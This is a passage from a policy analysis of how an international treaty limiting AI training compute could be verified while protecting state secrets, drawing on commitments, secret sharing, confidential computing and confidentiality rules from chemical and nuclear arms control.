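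Philippe and colleagues make clear that the plan depends on inspections. It also depends on good intelligence, because with 150 sites, a random pick would find one about 0.1% of the time. The United States would have to know roughly where to look, and North Korea would learn from each question what the United States knew.

For AI, the weakest part would probably be the promise not to move anything. Satellites have a fair chance of noticing missiles on the road, but a van full of chips looks like any other van. So the treaty body would need frequent new commitments, perhaps with every 90-day update of the chip register. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the state sign each new commitment and include a hash of the previous one. This would prevent a ministry from disowning an old declaration or quietly replacing it.

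### Splitting a key among several holders

Only the ministry can open a hash commitment. If it refuses, or says it has lost the random number, the treaty body has only a 64-character hash, from which it cannot recover the declaration. To open a declaration without the ministry's help, the treaty body would have to store the full text in encrypted form, and a third party would have to hold the key.

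No single key holder would be acceptable to everyone, but the ministry could split the key among several. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing. Doing this with padlocks would be impractical, since a cabinet that any six of eleven scientists could open, but no five could, would need 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

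For a small example, let the secret be 7 and let any two of three holders be able to recover it. The ministry picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

y = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line gives 10, 13 and 16, which become the three shares 10, 2 and 5. The holders of 10 and 2 can find the slope by subtracting, since 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from the first share, to x = 0, gives 10 − 3 = 7. Any other pair of shares also gives 7.

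One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The holder of 10 knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but exactly one slope fits each possible secret from 0 to 10. A real key would use a prime number far larger than 11, and a higher threshold would use a curve instead of a line.

A dishonest holder could still spoil the opening by submitting a false share. Suppose the second holder submits 3 instead of 2. Combined with the first share, this gives a slope of 4 and a secret of 6, and nothing in the calculation shows that 6 is wrong. *Maximal Extractable Value (MEV) Protection on a DAG* (2022), a paper on blockchain trading, describes the same danger and notes that some schemes let the other parties check each holder's contribution. A treaty should require such a scheme.

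### Who should hold the shares

Holders can fail by refusing to open the seal when they should or by letting unauthorized people obtain their shares. For illustration, the table uses an 80% chance that each holder cooperates when asked and a 5% chance that each loses the share to a spy, independently of the others.

| Shares needed | Holders open the seal when asked | A spy collects enough shares |
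|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 51% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | Below 0.0001% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.1% |

Requiring three of five shares to open the seal makes it hard for any one country to force it open or keep it closed. One share could go to the declaring state, one to its main rival and three to countries that both accept. The rival could open the seal only with the help of two of those countries, and the declaring state could block it only if two of them also refused. In practice, the holders would not act independently. If two of the three countries depended on the declaring state for their defence, it would have something close to a veto.

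Requiring every key holder to take part is risky even when nobody objects. The International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three to count the votes. One of them lost his part, and the association had to annul the election (Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reprints its statement). heise online's *WTF* reported that two of the three parts would be enough for the new vote.

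A government that withholds its share is harder to replace than a trustee who forgets one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives its lowest rating, speculative, to a related idea in which several governments must sign before a training run can start. The idea's open questions include who chooses the signatories and what happens when one does not respond. An AI treaty would have to answer both before anyone needed to open a sealed declaration.

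The ministry could also deposit encrypted nonsense, which nobody would notice until someone opened the declaration. To deter this, the holders could regularly open a few declarations whose secrecy had expired.

### Getting an answer without seeing the data

A checker cannot use sealed data, but in some cases a computer can test the data and release only the result. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some processors, is meant to do this. In the process Baker and colleagues describe, both parties read and approve a program, then send their data in encrypted form. The chip gives only that program access to the data, and a digital signature shows that the result came from it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the approach with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools.

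If the program checks whether the example run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, the treaty body would learn only "yes". The treaty should fix the questions and let the checker ask each one once, because a checker who could keep choosing new limits would soon have the exact chip count. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find one number among 1,000.

The hardware is not ready for whole training runs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed both protected computing for treaty checks and cryptographic proof of training as "requires R&D", its category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. It reported that protected modes on AI chips did not yet extend across many chips, and that researchers had repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's older version of the technology. It cited an estimate that the treaty hardware it considered most needed, including on-chip meters,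 would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, that hardware would be in wide use by 2032 at the earliest.

Checking the figures in a declaration is a much smaller job, because a program on one ordinary processor can multiply the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. The two sides could guard that processor together in a locked room. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. The program would still check only the numbers the ministry had entered.

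Zero-knowledge proofs could do the same job without special hardware. They let a state prove a statement about sealed data mathematically, without opening the seal. The ministry could prove, for example, that its sealed total was below the limit. Perry and Zhukov combine these proofs with commitments in a "Warhead Passport" for tracking nuclear warheads. For a complete training run, such proofs still take far too much computation.

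*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes attaching secure devices to AI chips, which could confirm that a run met the rules without disclosing its exact size or test results. If the devices were scarce, states could use them only to test the finished model. That would reveal what the model could do, but not how much computing was used to train it.

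### Recording traffic without a processor that both sides trust

A rival may suspect that the manufacturer of any protected chip built in a back door. The June 2026 proposal by Cankaya and colleagues avoids this problem. Devices on the cables into and out of a data centre would hash all the data that passed through. The operator would keep the data and the checker would receive only the hashes. Later, the checker could pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a protected facility, which would rerun the work and check whether it produced the same hash.

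Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the light in the cable, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the checker, and the checker can confirm that nobody has altered them. Where the device needs random numbers, each side commits to one before seeing the other's, both reveal them, and the device combines the two, so neither side can steer the result. A treaty body could use the same method to choose at random which declarations to open.

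Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues put the upper limit for 100,000 chips answering customers all year at 1,260 petabytes of data, or about €22.5 million of hard disks, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. At about four bytes per token, the example run's 2 trillion tokens come to 8 terabytes, which would fit on one €500 disk.

The proposed device has not been built, although its inventors think a few engineers could build a demonstration version in months. It covers only the tapped cables. Someone could carry the example model out on a memory stick, so guards would still have to search people at the door. Even on the cables, an operator could hide information in the small random variations of a model's answers. The estimated leak is 40 megabits a second for 200,000 chips running at full capacity. For the ministry's 500 chips, that scales down to 0.1 megabits a second,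 and smuggling out 80 gigabytes of weights would take 74 days. A hall used only for training could avoid this leak by not answering outside queries.

### What a seal cannot do

Sealing a declaration stops a ministry from changing it later, but does not ensure that it is true. If a ministry sealed a total of 5×10^23 FLOP and the power meters then indicated 8×10^23, it could not claim to have declared the higher figure all along. But without the meters, nobody would have a reason to doubt the sealed figure.

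A treaty body that doesn't read a declaration also gets no warning from it. If the ministry honestly declared a run of 5×10^24 FLOP, five times the ban's limit, and the treaty body filed the code unopened, the model would be finished before the treaty body knew about it. If the whole declaration were sealed, inspectors also couldn't give the advance approval that the 2025 draft agreement requires.

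The treaty body should read the fields that decide whether a run is legal, such as the FLOP total, the number format, the chip count and whether the model is new. These are among the less sensitive fields. The ministry could seal the purpose, the exact dates and the training records, which matter mainly if something looks wrong.

### When to open a seal

The treaty would have to define the events that open a seal, and it should rely on measurements and dates where it can. A seal could open when a meter reading exceeds the declared total by more than the instrument's error, when a state requests an exemption that depends on the run's purpose, when the declaration is selected in a random draw, or when the secrecy period ends. If opening required a vote instead, a state with enough allies could keep its seals closed regardless of the meter readings.

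Opening sealed declarations at random works better against habitual cheating than against a single violation. If a treaty body received 200 sealed declarations a year, 20 of them false, opening 20 at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one false declaration. If only one were false, the chance would be 10%.

When the evidence is ambiguous, the treaty body could open a seal in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and a closer investigation. The checker could then ask for more detailed answers from protected tests. Then more people could examine the declaration directly, starting with the state's own employees and ending, if necessary, with foreign inspectors reading the code. In extreme cases, the checker could demand that the state switch off its chips during the investigation.

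No rule can force a government to hand over a random number or a share of a key, but the treaty could treat refusal as a failure to demonstrate compliance and let the treaty body withhold approval for the state's next runs until the seal was open. That would matter to a ministry with a long programme, but not to one that needed only a single model and already had it.

### Codes that fail later

Seals must also hold for as long as the secrets matter. The purpose of the example run, for instance, may need to stay secret for 30 years. SHA-1, an older hash function, failed when researchers produced two different documents with the same code, which experts had expected for years. A state that could do the same with its declaration could file one version and open another. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several functions, perhaps one chosen by each side, so that the seal holds if any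 one of them does. States could also renew their commitments when doubts arose about a function, provided they did so before it failed.

A failure of this kind need not expose the contents of a hash commitment. If the random number is much longer than the code, almost every possible chip count would produce the same code when combined with some random number, and even unlimited computing power could not show which count was real. Encrypted text has no such protection, so a spy could copy a deposited declaration and keep it until the encryption fails, just as with an uploaded one.

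For a document of a few pages, the ministry could avoid encryption by splitting the text itself. Shamir's method works on any data cut into blocks, and each share is no larger than the original. If three shares were needed to recover the text, a thief with two would learn nothing, however powerful their computer. The ministry could also issue new shares every year and have the holders destroy the old ones, so that shares stolen in different years could not be combined.

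## Deciding what other governments may see

Once the treaty body holds a declaration it can read, other member governments will want to read it too. They have a fair claim, since they gave up training runs of their own in return for the ministry's promise to obey the same limits. But the submarine that the ministry recorded may belong to one of them.

Arms control offers three models for sharing declarations. The OPCW sends them to every member. The IAEA keeps most of what states tell it confidential and reports to a board. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, exchanged data on their nuclear forces with no international staff in between.

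### Sending declarations to every member

Under paragraph 2(b) of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, every member routinely receives the data it needs to be assured that the others are complying. These data include all initial and annual declarations, along with general reports on verification results.

The OPCW policy calls this need to know "unconditional", so it covers even Highly Protected items. Staff need no further approval to send the data, and the declaring state can't stop them. For the two higher levels, staff record how many copies they made and who received them.

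A receiving government must protect each item according to its confidentiality level and, if asked, describe how it does so. The annex does not give the OPCW the right to visit that government's offices to check.

Stricter rules apply to requests that go beyond the routine data. If one state wants specific information about another, for instance to clear up a doubt about compliance, the Director-General or a single senior official must confirm the need, and the other state must agree.

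Under this model, the ministry could not use its markings to keep any compulsory field of the declaration from other governments. If the treaty required a statement of purpose, the government with the submarine would receive it, marked Highly Protected. The ministry would therefore have to win its argument when states negotiated the declaration form. Its code and training data would be safer because they would stay at the site, so the treaty body would have no copy to send.

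### Reporting to a board

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, starts from the opposite position, that the IAEA may not publish what it learns through safeguards or pass it to any state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to the Board of Governors and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but "only to the extent necessary" for the agency to do its job. It may publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. The 1968 rules were slightly looser because they let the Board publish summarised lists without asking those states.

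In practice, the readership is wider than the paragraph suggests. The Board has 35 members, but the agency sends its reports on Iran to all of its approximately 180 member states.

If an AI treaty copied paragraph 5, the board might see the example run only as part of a yearly total. But if inspectors had doubts about the run, the board would need details to judge the case. A ministry that had followed the rules could therefore lose secrets because its power meter gave a strange reading.

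### Exchanging data directly between rivals

As Scher and colleagues note, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the later strategic arms treaties left verification to the two parties. Inspectors worked for their own governments. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) quotes the INF rule that inspectors could disclose what they had learned only with the permission of the *inspecting* party. Under this rule, an American inspector needed Washington's permission but not Moscow's. The two governments could take disagreements about this or any other provision to a joint commission.

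Under New START, the last of these treaties, the United States and Russia gave each other a detailed account of their missiles, bombers and bases twice a year. The United States published overall totals for both countries but not the detailed Russian figures. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States then withheld its own data, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The exchange depended on reciprocity: each side held the other's secrets, so either could answer a leak or a refusal in kind. A small country with one classified run has much less to withhold from a superpower with hundreds.

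More than two countries can also exchange information directly. Greco explains that under the Vienna Document of 1990, European and North American states agreed to give one another details of their forces, military budgets and plans to deploy major weapons. The commitment was political, not legally binding. The agreement suggests that governments will share some military information widely, though the size of an army is easier to disclose than a recording of a particular submarine.

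### Where the 2025 draft agreement fits

The 2025 draft agreement combines features of the IAEA's Board and the superpower treaties. Its Executive Council is modelled on the Board but would start with only two members, the United States and China. Under the article on training, the treaty body would share information about declared runs with both governments to support their own verification. The article does not specify whether this information is only the FLOP total or everything the staff have seen. It also sets no rules for how the two governments must protect what they receive.

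OPCW and IAEA inspectors are not allowed to report to their own governments, but the draft's American and Chinese inspectors presumably would, as inspectors under the INF Treaty did.

If the ministry were American, China would receive the information, and the United States would receive China's in return. If it were French, the United States and China would both receive the information, but France would have no right to see theirs. The council could also invite selected countries to its discussions and give them relevant sensitive information, and the draft does not require the declaring state's consent.

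The formula for the chance of a leak gives a rough comparison of the models. Suppose the chemical model has 193 members, as the OPCW does, and a country outside the council and the board declares the example run. Suppose also that five officials in each receiving government read the file, and each official has a 0.1% chance of leaking it within a year.

| Model | Foreign governments with the file | Readers | Chance of a leak in a year |
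|---|---|---|---|
| Every member | 192 | 960 | 62% |
| A 35-member board | 35 | 175 | 16% |
| The 2025 draft | 2 | 10 | 1% |
| Direct exchange with one rival | 1 | 5 | 0.5% |

The figures count only unauthorised disclosure, which makes the narrow models look safer than they are. If the submarine belongs to China, the ministry suffers most of the damage as soon as Chinese officials lawfully open the file, so it might well prefer to tell 50 distant governments but not China.

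### Releasing information beyond the members

The OPCW uses "release" for disclosure to anyone outside the organisation and its member governments, such as a newspaper, the United Nations or a state that has not joined. The Director-General may publish general information that doesn't concern a particular member. Unclassified information about a member can be published only at that member's request or with its consent. Other requests for publication go to the Executive Council or the Conference, where all members sit.

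Confidential information can go to outside bodies on limited terms. Suppose the power meters at the ministry's site indicated twice the declared amount of training, and the treaty body wanted to take the case to the UN Security Council. Under the OPCW's rules, the Director-General would draft a proposal, remove details that the recipients did not need, and confirm that they could protect the rest. The proposal could set conditions, such as requiring diplomats to return the papers after the meeting or to view the figures only on a screen.

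If the ministry's government consented, release could go ahead. Otherwise, the Council or the Conference would have to decide that the recipient had a clear need to know and that release served the Convention.

The policy is ambiguous about what happens if a state refuses consent. One paragraph leaves the decision to the Council or the Conference whenever the state has not consented. Another requires the Director-General to obtain the state's written consent when preparing the proposal, and also bars a state from using a refusal to avoid its obligations. An AI treaty should specify whether a vote can override a refusal.

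Even a clear rule would not bind all countries equally. The 2025 draft's council decides by consensus, so if it decided on releases, the United States and China could each block the release of their own files to the United Nations, but other countries could not.

### How reports on Iran reach the press

On 13 November 2026, the IAEA circulated a confidential report on Iran to its member states. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted the report and was online by 10:30 that morning, Vienna time. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) followed within an hour. The coverage revealed that the agency could not say where one of Iran's enrichment plants was, and that Iran had written a letter stressing the importance of confidentiality.

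This was not unusual. Journalists had seen the agency's confidential report of May 2025 and another in June 2026; AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* quoted the second. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections points at Isfahan* (2026) described one from February 2026 and noted that the United States could use it to argue that Iran had not been open. The leaker could be an IAEA employee, but a government is the likelier source because so many governments receive each report just before it appears in the press.

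Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, blamed the leak on the amount of detail in the agency's reports and the way it distributes them. He held the agency primarily responsible for protecting the information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

These leaks suggest that the 0.1% assumption is much too low for politically useful documents. If five people in each of 180 governments read a report, a leak on the first day is 95% likely even if each person has only a 0.33% chance of leaking it that day. That is more than three times the assumed risk for a whole year. Real readers don't act independently, since the same official may leak every time, but that wouldn't help the ministry.

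An AI treaty body should write anything it sends to all members as if newspapers would print it the same day. It could keep sensitive details in a separate file for the few people who need them, which would protect the ministry better than a stronger warning on the cover.

### Iran's accusation that the IAEA helped its enemies

In 2025, Iran also made the much more serious charge that Director-General Rafael Grossi had secretly worked with Israel, and said its intelligence services had obtained documents showing this. According to Fair Observer, Iran claimed that he had given Israeli intelligence the locations and details of nuclear research sites and the names of scientists. In November 2026, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, again accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its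 adversaries*, 2026).

The public evidence is thin. When Iranian media published some of the documents in June 2025, Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) said they appeared to prove nothing, though an Israeli newspaper is not a neutral source. Grossi called the claims "lies" and, according to The Jerusalem Post, argued that the sites Israel and the United States attacked were already well known. That argument answers the charge about locations better than the one about scientists' names.

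One case provides some evidence in the agency's favour. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and Israel began its bombing campaign the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit. According to the November 2026 report, as quoted by Reuters, the agency still does not know the plant's exact location. If that is correct, it had no precise coordinates to give anyone, although a ministry official reading those dates might conclude that declaring a site gets it bombed.

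The agency has also accused Iran of spying. In May 2025, it reported "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents, an allegation Iran called slanderous, according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that the documents included questions for coming inspections. A ministry that obtained such questions could prepare its answers and clean up its records. An AI treaty body would therefore need to protect its inspection plans as carefully as the declarations it receives.

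### What followed the accusation

On 2 July 2025, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Any inspection now needs approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council, according to Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with IAEA* (2025). Confidentiality was only part of the dispute. Iran also accused the agency of siding with the West and giving Israel a justification for its strikes, which began a day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in violation of its obligations. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) attributes the law to security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

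The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. The Associated Press reported that, by mid-November, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had visited only one Iranian facility since June 2025, the Bushehr power plant. They could not verify a stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which they would normally check every month. Iran maintained that it would resume full safeguards when conditions allowed.

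Iran has set demanding conditions for inspections. In August, Eslami ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until a wartime procedure was approved (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). At the end of November, he was still rejecting the IAEA's demands and wanted it to condemn the strikes (ANI, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

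An AI treaty body could also be accused of leaking what governments declare to it, and it would be no better able to disprove the charge. It could show a ministry the log of everyone who had opened its declaration, but that would not prove that none of them talked. A government could then cite the suspected leak as grounds for stopping inspections, whether as a convenient excuse or out of an understandable fear of attack.

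Outsiders can also raise the risk of leaks by offering rewards. In its letter to the agency, Iran complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Few analysts at an international body earn that much in a lifetime, so a similar offer for information on classified training runs could make every reader more likely to leak it.

### Inspectors as cover for a government's spies

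Governments have used inspectors for espionage at least once. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it relied on governments for information and borrowed their experts and equipment.

In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. It had hidden some of its equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, reportedly without telling the commission. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, and the reports supported that accusation.

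UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced the commission with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees, no longer on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only one way, from governments to the inspectors. Inspections did not resume until November 2002.

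Sharing rules could not have stopped the United States from spying through UNSCOM, because it used the inspectors' access and equipment and did not need to see UNSCOM's files. A rival that supplied the power meter for the ministry's hall could likewise hide a radio inside it. The ministry should be able to examine any such device, or choose one at random from a batch and take it apart.

The 2025 draft would at least be open about which governments its inspectors report to, though they would learn just as much as if this were hidden. A ministry that knew a visitor reported to Beijing could plan for it, whereas the inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be working for the United Nations.

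### Intelligence that the accused may not see

Governments also give inspectorates secrets about other countries, such as satellite images, intercepted messages and stolen papers, and often forbid the inspectors to pass them on. Under this practice, called originator control, whoever supplied an item decides who else may see it, which protects the source. If the treaty body showed a ministry a photograph taken inside its own computer hall, the ministry could work out where the photographer had stood.

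The IAEA's file on Iran's alleged weapons studies shows how difficult it is to decide what other governments may see. The agency set out its evidence in an annex to a November 2011 report, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. According to Trend's account of an agency report from that period, one unnamed member state thought some of the work might have continued until the previous year. The account attributes a claim about calculations of nuclear explosions to information from two countries. In 2008, the agency had acknowledged that it was not authorised to give Iran copies of much of the material.

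Iran has used this against the agency ever since. In comments published by IRNA (2024), it dismissed an allegation about a secret plant at Varamin as based on "false and fabricated documents" from an "ill-intended entity". It later complained that it had not known of key allegations before the agency reported them, according to Iran International. Some of the agency's material does come from an enemy, Israel, whose intelligence service raided an Iranian nuclear archive in 2018. The Jerusalem Post noted that the raid supplied significant portions of the agency's information on the programme.

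Iran's objection to the procedure is reasonable, because nobody can properly rebut a document they have not seen. It does not show that these documents were forged, since a document from an enemy can be genuine. The agency can reasonably answer that seeing the evidence early would have made it easier for Iran to clean up sites and relocate equipment, both of which the Institute for Science and International Security lists among Iran's responses to the investigation.

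In November 2024, the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for an assessment of Iran's past activities based on "all information available" (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, GOV/2025/25, 2025). Members voting on such an assessment may not know how much of it rests on secret tips.

### How an AI treaty body could use a secret tip

Suppose a rival government tells the treaty body that the ministry's "new" model is an old one with further training, which would put the example run far over the post-training ceiling. The rival bases this claim on an intercepted telephone call and won't show the ministry the transcript.

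As an illustration, if 5% of classified runs broke the rules, and rival governments reported a violation in 80% of those runs and 10% of the rest, 1,000 runs would produce 40 correct reports and 95 false ones. Only 30% of the reports would be correct. If two governments independently reported the same violation, the probability that it had occurred would rise to 77%. But if both reports were based on the same telephone call, the probability would stay at 30%, and the treaty body might have no way to know that they shared a source.

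Given those numbers, a tip is good grounds for an investigation but weak grounds for finding a violation. The treaty body could use it to decide which evidence to examine, then base its finding only on evidence that the ministry could see and dispute. If the tip concerned the start of training, inspectors could open the sealed records of the starting weights. They should also open some randomly chosen records, because if they always went straight to the relevant ones, the ministry would soon start looking for a spy.

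The 2025 draft's article on training does not require inspectors to give a reason when they withhold approval. A superpower could therefore block the example run because of intelligence that neither the ministry nor the treaty body had seen.

### Weighing wide sharing against narrow sharing

Wide sharing lets governments check the treaty body's work. If only the staff see the evidence, members have to take the verdict on trust, and those who distrust the staff have little reason to accept it. Greco warned in 1991, based on the IAEA's experience, that overly strict confidentiality rules could hamper the openness needed for confidence in a treaty, though he thought the agency had protected secrets well.

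The agency's annual safeguards report later became less informative, according to FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from a Washington think tank. The edition for 2000 showed how often inspectors had met their goals and included an analysis of the failures that did not name the plant or country. The 2010 edition still showed that inspectors had met their goals at 23 of 31 fuel and conversion plants in one group of countries. The 2015 edition listed 139 inspections at 29 such plants but no success rate, so members could no longer judge how well the inspections had gone.

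Reporting failures without names would work less well for an AI treaty than for the IAEA. The IAEA's 2000 figures included 276 facilities with weapons-usable material, enough to make an unnamed one hard to identify. If only four countries declared classified runs, readers could often guess which one had caused a problem.

A treaty could instead give all members one figure that lets them check the compute limit. The example run used 500 H100 chips for 29 days, or 14,500 chip-days. If the treaty body told members only that a run had used 14,500 H100 chip-days in 16-bit format, they could calculate that, at 50% utilisation, the chips performed about 6.2×10^23 operations, safely below 10^24. But they could not tell whether the ministry had 500 chips or 5,000, when it used them, or how skilled its engineers were.

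The council could also see the declared FLOP total and the evidence that the model was new. Only the staff could see the site's location, and the purpose and exact dates could remain sealed. Any clause modelled on paragraph 2(b) would need an explicit exception for this arrangement, because it would otherwise entitle every member to the whole declaration.

Members would still have to trust the staff about the chips, the number format and the model's origin. A panel of three member states, replaced each year, could give them some independent assurance by reading the full files for a random tenth of the runs and reporting whether the verdicts followed from the evidence. With five readers per state and the original assumption of a 0.1% chance of a leak per reader, the panel would add only about 0.15 percentage points to the example run's chance of a leak that year. The ministry would need the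 right to exclude at least one state, presumably the one with the submarine, from reading its files.

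## Inspecting a classified site without exposing it

Inspectors would eventually visit the ministry's data centre if a meter reading didn't match the declaration or a rival government gave them a tip. Arms control treaties handle such visits through managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The host may conceal items, but it must then find another way to convince the inspectors that it isn't hiding a violation.

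The limits agreed at the site would matter a great deal under the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors on a challenge inspection would have to pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement, but the same article requires the treaty body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including inspection results, without filtering. The ministry should therefore expect both governments to read any secret that an inspector writes down.

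### What the host may cover and what it owes in return

Part C of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex lets a state take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect its secrets, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. The state can point out equipment, papers or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors must carry out their work in the least intrusive way that is still effective. Agreements on individual facilities specify in advance which areas inspectors may enter and which records they may read.

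Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of a violation can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the procedure. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. If it has never declared the site, it may dispute the boundary, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival. They then have 84 hours to inspect, unless the state agrees to more.

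The host and inspectors negotiate access to each place on the site. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of a sample to whether certain listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to an area.

A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion by other means. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Under the INF Treaty, as Greco explains, a host could show that a covered object was not a banned missile by having it measured or weighed. The chemical weapons rules let a state limit access to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation.

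Greco noted in 1991 that the negotiators had not decided who would make the final decision if the host and the inspectors disagreed. The final text doesn't clearly give that decision to either side. The host controls the covers, but the inspectors write the report, which must assess how much access they had and whether it was enough.

### The nuclear version

The IAEA's Additional Protocol normally gives a state 24 hours' notice of a visit, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site for other work. Under Article 7, the state can request managed access to stop the spread of proliferation-sensitive information, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets.

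State secrecy in general is not on the list. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that Australia suggested national security as a ground and Germany suggested classified information. The Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it wanted, and the final text includes neither term. Germany was mainly worried about centrifuge designs, which the first ground covers.

The state decides which items fall under a permitted ground for restricting access. But its restrictions may not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The negotiators understood that the IAEA would decide what was necessary. On paper, this puts nuclear inspectors in a stronger position than chemical weapons inspectors.

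An AI treaty that copied Article 7 unchanged would not protect the ministry's sonar recordings. The ministry might be able to withhold a floor plan on physical protection grounds, but a recording of a foreign submarine fits none of the article's three grounds. Negotiators could add a narrow ground for what the training data records and how the state collected it. That would protect the recordings without letting the ministry hide its chip count.

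The protocol also encourages states to name in advance the places where they may want managed access. The IAEA Secretariat said this had helped avoid surprises in field trials. In those trials, inspectors who asked for short-notice access to another part of a site got it within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases.

### What may leave the site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, the team ends an inspection by giving the host a signed list of everything it intends to take away, with copies of the written information and data. The host countersigns to show that it has seen the list. Host staff take any photographs the inspectors ask for, and each side keeps a copy. Host staff normally take the chemical samples too, while inspectors watch, and the host may keep part of each one.

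The OPCW policy presumes that anything missing from the list is irrelevant to the inspection. If the host considers an item confidential and has not received a copy, inspectors may remove it only with the host's consent. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only at the inspected plant can stay there in locked storage.

If inspectors pick up an unrelated secret by accident, they may not share it, even within the team, and they must return it or destroy it under the host's supervision. Because a chemical trace on a sleeve can reveal a process, they may have to change clothes, leave personal items outside or clean their instruments. They can send a contaminated device to the Secretariat under joint seal for cleaning, or leave behind the part that holds the secret. They leave the whole device behind only as a last resort. The host can't use these rules to delay the inspection, or to keep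 a finding out of the preliminary report if the team still considers it relevant after full consultation.

The 2025 draft agreement's ban on removing "electronic storage devices or data" would, read literally, cover a notebook page with a meter reading. A signed list would be more workable. For the example run, inspectors could take away one form recording whether the serial numbers matched, the total was within the limit and the model was new. A form with ten yes-or-no boxes holds only ten bits, while the model's 80 gigabytes hold about 640 billion, so nobody could smuggle the weights out on the form. An inspector could still remember more than the form recorded.

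Exit searches would have to be stricter than in chemical inspections. In a challenge inspection, the OPCW team may check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. Greco describes a treaty on tanks and other conventional weapons in Europe that let hosts refuse to open any container less than two metres wide, high or long. Both rules suit objects much bulkier than a memory stick. The 2025 draft lets officials inspect people as well as vehicles leaving a suspected site.

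### Inside the ministry's data centre

Chemical inspectors can often work without using a plant's computers, so the host may log the computers off. But inspectors at a data centre come to check the computers themselves. An AI treaty could adapt the chemical measures as follows.

| The host may | At the data centre | What it could offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove papers | Clear desks and whiteboards | Nothing, if the papers are unrelated |
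| Cover equipment | Cover cabinets that it says hold no AI chips | A power reading for each, and a look inside some |
| Log off computers | Blank any screen showing data or code | Agreed queries, typed by its own staff |
| Limit sample analysis | Hide some columns of the training log | Times, chip numbers and the error at the start |
| Admit one inspector | Let one person into the hall | A place at the exits for the rest of the team |

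An inspector at the racks would see about 63 servers with eight H100s each, their serial numbers, and the cables between them. These reveal little about sonar and more about the supplier, though a cabinet of unusual signal-processing equipment could hint at the purpose.

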